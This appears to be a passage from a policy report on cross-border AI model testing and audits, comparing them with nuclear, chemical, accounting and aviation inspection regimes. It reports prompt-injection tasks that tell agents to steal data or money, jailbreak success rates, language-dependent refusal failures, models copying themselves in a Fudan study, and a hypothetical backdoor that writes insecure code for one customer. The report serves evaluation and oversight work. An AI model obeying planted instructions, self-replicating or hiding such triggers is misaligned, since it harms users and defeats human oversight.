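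The third exercise was the largest, with nine members taking part. The United States did not take part, although the testers used an American version of one of the tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work.

| Member | Data leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran the main tests; Hindi | None recorded |
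| United Kingdom | None recorded | Led; ran tests |
| Australia | Checked English grading; Mandarin | Ran tests; analysed transcripts |
| EU AI Office | None recorded | Ran tests; analysed transcripts |
| France | Contributed tasks; tried another model and grading prompt; French | None recorded |
| South Korea | Checked English grading; varied model size and settings; Korean | Analysed transcripts |
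| Japan | Checked English grading; Japanese | None recorded |
| Canada | Farsi and Telugu | Analysed transcripts |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks; Kiswahili | Analysed transcripts |

Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain which countries run the tests.

For the tests on data leaks and fraud, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. The tools were simulated so that the agents couldn't harm anyone. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle. For example, an agent might have to email one of several people with the same name.

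To pass, an agent had to refuse the malicious tasks, ignore the hidden instructions and complete the harmless tasks safely, asking for clarification where necessary. Model A, a large closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging 46%. Model B, a smaller model with published weights, passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%.

These rates reflect agents' competence as well as their safety. In English, technical failures spoiled about 30% of the harmless tasks. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because their tools failed. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at using it.

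The exercise also revealed dangers that English tests alone would miss. One of Kenya's tasks required the agents to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

Two more models graded the agents' work. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it for starting, while some of the grading models passed it because it had not finished.

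The human graders also disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders gave a pass or fail to almost everything, while others often chose "not applicable". Even the English results vary between the report's chapters. The Canadian chapter gives Model A's pass rate as 57.1%, the Korean chapter as 59.5% and the French chapter as 60%. The teams may have treated unclear cases differently, but the report doesn't explain the gap.

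In the cybersecurity tests, two other models with published weights, E and F, had to break into practice systems and find a hidden piece of text. They made ten attempts at each task. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on an easier set of 79 tasks and 10.5% on a harder set of 40. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively.

Some of these scores are probably too low. On the easier set, testers found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong file name, which ruined four of ten attempts.

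The report also contradicts itself about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In its detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and so does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a public summary. A foreign official who read only the summary would be misinformed about both models. Even careful partners make such mistakes, which is a good reason to share data as well as conclusions.

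Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise by October 2026, so the Network has published no joint test of the kind of agents that broke into real companies' systems that summer.

### What the 2026 guidance settles

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is voluntary advice for outside evaluators.

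To address several problems from the exercises, the guidance says evaluators should decide exactly what they want to measure before they start and score every model by the same rules. They may adjust the instructions to get each model's best performance, but they should do this on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise, they might find instructions that work only on the test questions. The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final result.

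Evaluators should also check automated graders against human judgement and report how uncertain their results are. They should keep complete logs and record the model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on. Another country could then find the cause of a difference like the one in the 2024 mathematics scores much faster.

The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions, mainly to measure what a model can do. It leaves out most of the problems specific to testing agents, trying to break safeguards, and measuring how likely a model is to misbehave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow all of it, get the same score and still disagree about whether a company should release the model. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*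 (2026).

Another open question is what an evaluator with little money should do first. The French institute suggests starting from the decision the test is meant to inform, and running a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. This is useful advice for a small institute, but a quick test may not persuade another government.

Members are also still working out what evaluators should share. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways around safeguards. Withholding these from the public is sensible, but a partner government may need them to check a result.

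In 2024 the three institutes had to exchange code and logs to find the errors, even though the model and the questions were public. With a closed model, the developer's contract or the home state's export rules might forbid such an exchange. The guidance doesn't cover what members should show each other in private.

### What a country needs before it accepts a foreign audit

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's audits in place of their own. This saves money, spares developers repeated inspections, and reduces the number of people who handle their secrets. But a country that gives up its own audits needs some protection in return.

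Countries first need a common standard. A European official who relied on an audit under Illinois's SB 315 or the proposed FRONTIER Act would learn whether the company had met American legal requirements, not European ones. Countries could agree on a core set of requirements, such as how a company must test its models for cyberattack abilities, and let each country add its own.

The auditors must also be similarly competent. Australia would probably be glad to accept AISI's work, but Britain might hesitate to rely on Australia's much smaller institute. Checking competence takes time. The European Union and the United States agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took until July 2019 to finish assessing the EU countries' inspectors.

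A country that relies on another's audit of a frontier model needs enough evidence to notice a mistake, which means at least the full report, the test conditions and a sample of the logs. It also needs the right to reopen the audit, because the developer may update the model or someone may find a new way around its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

### How medical regulators share one audit

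Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have such an arrangement for medical devices. Their Medical Device Single Audit Program began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017.

Suppose a company makes insulin pumps and sells them in all five countries. It hires an auditing firm that the regulators have approved. The auditors examine how the company designs and tests its pumps and handles complaints. They apply an international standard, ISO 13485, and each country's extra requirements. They return every year and repeat the full audit every third year.

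The auditors grade each failing from 1 to 5. A first failing in a part of the system that directly affects the product's safety or performance starts at 3, and a repeated one at 4. The auditors add a point if the company had no written procedure, and another if a faulty device left the company's control. If the company failed to test its pumps properly for the first time, had no procedure for doing so and shipped faulty ones, the grade would be:

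3 + 1 + 1 = 5

A single 5, or more than two 4s, obliges the firm to alert the regulators within five working days.

The regulators share the report, but each decides what to do with it. Canada requires the program's certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the audit in place of a routine inspection, but can send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. Each country still decides whether a particular device may be sold.

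The regulators also assess the auditing firms. They visit the firms' offices, check the auditors' qualifications and watch them work, and they can withdraw a firm's approval. This oversight matters because the manufacturer chooses and pays its auditor, as AI developers do. A firm that is too lenient with a client risks losing its approval in five markets.

AI regulators could copy this division of labour. One audit could establish whether a developer guards its weights, keeps complete logs and follows its own release rules. Each country would then decide whether to allow a particular model. Governments could start with audits of company practices, because these audits don't require them to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

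Other parts would be harder to copy. ISO 13485 dates from 1996, and the United States based its own rules on it only in February 2026. AI has no standard nearly as settled. A yearly visit suits a factory better than a developer that releases a new model every few months. All five medical regulators can keep a device off their markets, while most of the Network's members have no comparable power over AI models. Even in the mature field of medical devices, the European Union has taken part only as an observer.

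The largest difference is secrecy. The medical program works because all the regulators can read the report, but a government that treats a frontier model as a security asset may refuse to share a report on it.

### When country A passes a model and country B has doubts

Suppose countries A and B recognise each other's audits and have agreed that a model passes a cybersecurity test if it completes fewer than 20 of 100 tasks. A's institute tests a new closed model and passes it because it completes only 8. B suspects that faults in the test environment lowered the model's score, as may have happened in July 2025. But A has classified the tasks and will not release the logs.

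A could at least tell B how many of the 92 failures involved a fault. If none did, B has little reason to object on this ground. If 40% did, about 37 results are in doubt, and the model would have to complete only 12 of those tasks to reach 20 and fail the test. B therefore needs some information from the logs to judge how strong the evidence from a score of 8 is.

A could fix the faults and repeat the 37 tasks, but B would have to trust the new result too. B would learn more if A let an official from B with suitable clearance read the logs in A. If A refused, B could send its own secret tasks to run on protected hardware in A. Once the model was on sale, B could also test it through the API, though only with the model's safeguards on.

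If A rejects all of these, the outcome depends on what the agreement says about unresolved doubts. If B had to accept the audit until B proved the model dangerous, A could win any dispute by withholding the evidence. If B could reject the audit over any doubt, it could use the rule to protect its own AI companies from competition. A fairer agreement would require B to state a specific doubt and propose a test that could settle it. A might then have 30 days to run the test or show B the evidence. If A did neither, B could stop recognising the cybersecurity part of the audit and bar its ministries and power stations from using the model, while everyone else could still use it.

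B might also see all the evidence and still disagree with A, as Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. A recognition agreement can't remove such disagreements, so it should leave each country free to decide about its own market, as the medical regulators do.

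## What do inspections in other fields show?

Governments already admit foreign inspectors to nuclear plants, chemical factories and accounting firms, and they let an international body grade their aviation regulators. In all four fields, some states have wanted to keep inspectors out or limit what they saw.

### Nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires all its members to accept these checks, called safeguards, except the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France).

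Most countries' nuclear safeguards follow a model agreement that the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s. The agency's director general proposes each inspector by name, giving nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If it refuses or objects, it doesn't have to give a reason, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors.

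In September 2023 Iran used this right to remove several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group of inspectors for the country. Rafael Grossi, the director general, called the move disproportionate and unprecedented but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. The agreement does not define how many refusals amount to obstruction, so a state can remove the people who know its plants best and still claim to be cooperating.

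On a routine visit, inspectors can see the plant's nuclear records and go to agreed "strategic points", where they measure material and check instruments. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not hinder them. Plants usually get between a day and a week's notice, though the agency can make some visits unannounced. If a design is especially sensitive, the agency has to study it on the state's premises, so no copy leaves. The agency may report what it learns to its own board where necessary, but it can't publish even a summary about a country's material unless the states directly concerned agree.

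The inspectors' main result is a number. For each area of a plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency must also state its margin of error, and if that is 3 kg, the plant may have lost nothing. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten times that amount, which is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras.

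The model agreement limits how much inspection a plant has to accept. For a large plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum is:

person-days of inspection = 30 × √E

Here E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could receive up to 600 person-days of inspection a year. A plant with four times as much could receive up to 1,200, only twice as many. The ceiling for such plants is always at least 450 person-days.

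If the International Atomic Energy Agency thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can seek a special inspection beyond the places it usually inspects. In 1992, its analysis of samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection of two further sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the case to the UN Security Council, but despite good evidence of a false declaration, other governments could not make North Korea allow the inspection, and it never did. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

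### Undeclared sites and managed access

Measuring declared material can't reveal an undeclared plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Yearly inspections of declared sites had missed almost all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

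In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept on top of their safeguards agreements. The IAEA explained that inspectors now had to look for undeclared material and activities too. States under the protocol declare more, including some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces for tiny particles, which may reveal past work even after someone has cleaned the room. The protocol also limits how long a state can delay approving an inspector. If the state doesn't reject the inspector within three months, the inspector is considered accepted.

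Wider access puts more secrets at risk, so the protocol provides for managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question while the inspected party shields unrelated secrets. A state can ask for it to protect trade secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. Officials might cover a control panel, for example, or let an inspector take a sample from a room without examining the machines. But these restrictions must not prevent the agency from establishing whether the site contains undeclared nuclear material or activities.

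Under the nuclear rule, the two sides must find an arrangement that still lets the inspectors answer the question. That condition would be worth copying in an AI audit. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo instead lets the assessors tell readers which questions they could not answer.

States can also stop applying the protocol. Iran did so in February 2021, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

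### Chemical factories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under a 1993 treaty. Its work resembles an AI audit in that many of the sites belong to private companies with ordinary customers and valuable trade secrets. The OPCW inspects these companies because a chemical used to make a product such as plastic can also be a weapon.

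OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the amount of inspection according to the danger. A plant working with significant quantities of chemicals that are close to weapons gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit lasting up to four days. For chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, the notice is five days and the visit normally lasts one day. The number of visits to these lower-risk plants, together with other chemical plants of interest, also has a yearly limit in each country:

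maximum visits = 3 + 5% of declared sites, but never more than 20

A country with 100 such sites could receive eight visits a year. One with 1,000 would receive at most 20, so the average site would be inspected at most once every 50 years. These visits may discourage a company from breaking the rules, but they are too rare to show that all the plants in a large country are following them.

The OPCW sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors, and the state has 30 days to reject any of them. It can also reject someone later, but once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that team. This is a useful improvement on the nuclear model, because a state can't wait to see who is coming and then reject the best specialist.

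Several practical measures protect trade secrets during OPCW inspections. Plant staff generally take the photographs and samples that inspectors ask for. The OPCW's analysis equipment can run in a restricted mode that identifies only chemicals relevant to the treaty, much like the AI test programs that output only a score. Government escorts accompany the inspectors, and a guide from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention tells the escorts to protect the plant's confidential information. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that samples needing further off-site analysis go to independent laboratories, which must take part in regular proficiency tests to keep that role.

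### The challenge inspection

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection. It can cover any site on the other country's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls this the most significant part of the treaty. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the procedure, which in outline works like this:

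1. The member sends a request that identifies the site and explains its suspicion.
2. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This requires three-quarters of its members to decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Nobody from the accusing or accused country may be on the team.
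4. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the site and what the team may see, while inspectors watch the exits. The state must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. The team has up to 84 hours inside, unless the state agrees to more.

The accused state may not refuse the inspection, but it can use managed access. Its officials may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. The accusing state can ask to send an observer. The accused state may refuse, but the final report must record the refusal.

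No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, probably because a request carries risks for the country making it. The request is a public accusation, and the accused country may respond with one of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone moved the evidence in time, the accused country can claim that they cleared it.

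Governments also have less confrontational options, such as asking each other for clarification or agreeing to fact-finding missions. Syria agreed to OPCW missions that investigated reported chemical attacks there. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

The unused procedure may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. Its history is a reason not to depend on AI inspections that only an accusing government can start. Companies and governments would probably accept regular audits more easily, because being chosen for one would not imply guilt. An agreement could also require an inspection after certain events, such as a model's escape from a test, so that no country had to accuse another.

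### American inspectors and Chinese accountants

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms rather than the companies they audit. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and gave it authority over foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities obstructed inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Chinese accountants said that handing over their papers could disclose state secrets, according to Conventus Law's *Agreement could resolve conflict over PCAOB inspection of auditors based in China*. The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a memorandum on enforcement in 2013, but it did not settle the dispute.

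In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that Chinese authorities were preventing full inspections, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban American trading in the shares of companies that used the affected accountants. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021.

On 26 August 2022, China signed an agreement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), China promised that the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, that its inspectors would see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and that they could interview everyone involved.

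The Chinese regulator described the agreement somewhat differently. Mondaq's *U.S. And Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement On Access To Audit Materials* (2022) reports that the regulator emphasised advance coordination, with papers passing through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. The two accounts do not formally conflict, but an accountant may speak less freely in front of a Chinese official, just as an OpenAI employee might in front of a manager.

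The agreement allowed inspectors to see restricted data, such as personal information, on a view-only basis. The law firm Davis Polk quotes the SEC as saying that nobody could withhold or redact material from the audit papers "for any reason". The PCAOB had already used view-only access in other countries, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* (2022). This arrangement is a precedent for letting foreign officials read an unredacted AI audit in a secure room.

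The PCAOB tested China's promises before accepting them. More than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks (PCAOB, 2022). They chose eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, without telling the Chinese authorities in advance. These included audits of large state-owned companies and sensitive industries that China had previously put off limits. In December the board concluded that it had complete access for the first time. Gensler, then chair of the SEC, pointed out that the finding concerned access, not the quality of the audits.

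The PCAOB (2023) reported that in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected, and three of the four by PwC Hong Kong, the accountants had not gathered enough evidence to support their work on a company's accounts or financial controls. The accounts were not necessarily false. Eight audits, chosen partly for risk, can't show how common the problem was, and the PCAOB had found similar failings on first inspections elsewhere. But investors had relied on work like this for years, and no American regulator had been able to check it.

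The threat to ban trading probably explains why China granted access when it did, because a decade of talks had failed and China signed an agreement within two years of the law. Congress then shortened the deadline from three years to two. The law also had a drawback, because five Chinese state-owned companies moved to leave American exchanges shortly before the agreement, which took them out of reach of both the PCAOB and American investors.

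Inspectors still have access, but the dispute isn't over. In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, a PCAOB board member said that inspectors were in their fourth year of work and had reported critical findings at every firm. About 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, and most used accountants based outside China. The board planned to look closely at them. Inspectors can reach those accountants without China's help, but the accountants may still be unable to examine a business in China properly.

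In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October, Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chairman to visit mainland China, where he spent four days, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards, and continued full access remains the key to cooperation.

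AI regulators could inspect auditors, as the PCAOB does. A foreign regulator could ask METR or Faculty for the working papers behind an audit, rather than asking Anthropic for a model, and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Those papers would contain some of the developer's secrets, so the developer would have to agree to their disclosure in its contract with the auditor, and an export licence might still be necessary. But the regulator would not need the weights or a large technical team of its own.

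### Grading aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the government bodies responsible for aviation safety. ICAO says it began these audits in 1999 and moved from periodic audits to continuous monitoring in January 2013. Its auditors examine whether a country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing problems, but they don't certify airlines.

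ICAO chooses the audit team, but the state has to let it in. Even aviation audits have few specialists to draw on. ICAO (2025) counted 29 auditors for air navigation and 14 for accident investigation, and one person can be counted in several fields.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions and give each country a score:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO publishes countries' audit results by subject, so anyone can see whether a regulator is weaker at inspecting aircraft or investigating accidents. Namibia's score rose from 57.39% in 2016 to a preliminary 72.31% in March 2023, New Era (2023) reported. South Africa received a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys (2026).

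A country can score well and still have one dangerous gap, because every question counts equally. ICAO therefore has a separate warning, called a significant safety concern. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that this warning means a state is not providing enough oversight, and does not necessarily mean a particular airline is unsafe.

ICAO can't ground aircraft, but other countries can act on its findings. After its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand reorganised its regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. The restrictions hurt airlines that may have been flying safely, which gave the Thai government a strong reason to fix its regulator.

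A similar audit could establish whether AISI, CAISI or the AI Office has enough skilled staff, keeps models secure and follows up on its findings. It would reveal few of the developers' secrets. It could also help with mutual recognition, because Australia and Britain would have an outside assessment of each other's testers. But a good regulator can still miss a dangerous model, and most countries don't yet have an AI testing body to audit.

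### How the regimes compare

| | Nuclear (IAEA) | Chemical (OPCW) | Accounting (PCAOB in China) | Aviation (ICAO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inspectors? | The agency | The OPCW | The PCAOB | ICAO |
| Who can refuse them? | The state, at any time | The state, but not after the OPCW announces an inspection | No published right to reject individuals, but China controls entry | The state controls entry |
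| What may they see? | Records and agreed points; more under the Additional Protocol | Relevant parts of declared plants; any site in a challenge inspection | Complete audit papers and the staff involved | The regulator's laws, records and staff |
| How do they protect secrets? | Managed access; sensitive designs stay in the country | Managed access; restricted sample analysis | View-only access to restricted data | They rarely need companies' secrets |
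| What follows a refusal? | The board, then possibly the UN Security Council | The OPCW's members, then possibly the Security Council | A ban on trading the companies' shares | Other countries may restrict the state's airlines |

In the last row, the accounting and aviation regimes have more dependable penalties. The Security Council has to agree on a response, and any of its five permanent members can block one. The SEC can ban trading under its own country's law, and Japan can restrict Thai flights without anyone else's approval.

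### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken from a plant is missing from its stock. If someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing however many copies existed. Computer chips are more like plutonium because inspectors can count them. But counting chips does not reveal what they are running, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

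Physical evidence is also harder to destroy than digital evidence. Particles on a wall can show what happened in a room years earlier, but a developer could delete a model and its logs within minutes. If AI inspections allowed the 108 hours that a state has before admitting chemical inspectors, the developer would have more than enough time to do so. Tamper-evident logs would help, but only if the developer had installed them before anyone became suspicious.

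Some forms of managed access used in chemical inspections would work badly in AI audits. A chemical inspector loses little when a company logs off its computers, because most of the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but most of an AI company's evidence is on its computers. Random selection would work better, because an auditor could choose 500 transcripts out of a million and the developer would not know in advance which ones to clean up.

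Inspectors can seal a nuclear container and check later whether anyone has opened it. A fingerprint of a model's weights can similarly show whether the weights have changed, but every routine update changes them, so an audit agreement would have to define which changes require a new test. The International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) continuous monitoring suits models that keep changing better than an annual visit does.

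The penalties may be the hardest part to copy. A Thai airline can't fly passengers to Tokyo without landing in Japan, and a Chinese company can't list in New York without meeting American rules. But an AI developer can serve foreign customers from computers at home. The customers' government can order it to stop, but some customers will get around the order.

Market size also matters. According to the PCAOB board member's speech, American stock markets account for nearly half the value of the world's listed companies, which made the threat to Chinese companies serious. Few governments acting alone could put that much pressure on an AI developer, but they could act together, as they can in aviation when many of them rely on the same audit.

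The nuclear regime also places its strictest duties on countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, accept nuclear inspections only voluntarily and on limited terms. According to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance when it accepted the Additional Protocol.

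The United States made a similar exception for chemical weapons inspections. A 1998 American law lets the president deny an inspection of any facility if it might threaten national security, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The Senate also required that samples collected in the United States be analyzed there. American negotiators would probably want the same exceptions in an agreement on AI, and would be most likely to exclude the most capable models.

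## Could the United States and China audit each other?

No public agreement lets the United States and China inspect each other's AI companies. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI. Researchers have worked out how rivals might check each other's data centres, but engineers still have to design much of the equipment. For now, each country can test only what the other's companies publish or sell. This favours the United States, because the best Chinese models have mostly come with open weights, unlike the best American ones.

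### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese frontier models because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to. It doesn't need the developers' permission, but it has needed approval from its superiors to publish. A former American diplomat recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders kept the results unpublished for months.

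In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. Testers also gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task, and agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents running American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

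A bank choosing a model for its customer service would want to know this. It matters less for estimating what a criminal could do, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, running the weights on cloud servers. The testers first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to check that they had set the model up properly. CAISI (2026) reports these results, among others:

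| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into practice systems | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing faults in software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

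To combine such scores, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of the tasks by finding the values that best fitted its test results. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier because it performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

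### How far to trust the eight months

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. CAISI used PortBench, whose tasks CAISI wrote and keeps private, and puzzles that few outsiders have seen. Private tests are harder for a developer to game, but DeepSeek can't check them for mistakes. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it can't have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

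CAISI could reasonably have made some of its other choices differently. It gave five fields equal weight, so cybersecurity, where DeepSeek V4 was far behind, counted as much as mathematics, where it was nearly level. CAISI compared prices with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it judged every other candidate too weak or too expensive to be comparable. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks.

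Evaluators disagree more about the trend than about who is ahead. CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index by the company Artificial Analysis shows the lead holding steady. Britain's AISI found it shrinking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. AISI put the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

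CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in its findings. When the September 2025 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may still be accurate, but a ministry in Brazil or Indonesia would have good reason to want a second opinion.

CAISI's latest assessment of a Chinese model appears to be that of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which it carried out with UK AISI, so the United States was not the only country testing the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome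 browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Its overall cyber score comes from this one benchmark, so the margin of error is wide.

### What published weights leave out

Published weights reveal little about how a company trained a model and nothing about its other models or its safety practices. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, or training on American models' answers (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). Similar answers from two models would suggest distillation, but the developers' training data and logs would be much better evidence, and no American agency has a right to see them.

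A tester can also miss behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and about 7% in English. An evaluator who tested only in English would have thought it fairly uncensored. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour and security. If someone had trained a model to write insecure code only for a particular customer, testers might never try the prompt that would reveal it.

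Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both open models, the tools to copy themselves to a new location. Llama succeeded in half the trials and Qwen in 90%. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated Chinese and American models for seven kinds of serious risk, including cyberattacks and deception, and found that none had crossed its "red lines". But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so it is harder for Chinese testers to get access to the best American models than for CAISI to get access to the best Chinese ones.

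### Why rivals find it harder than allies

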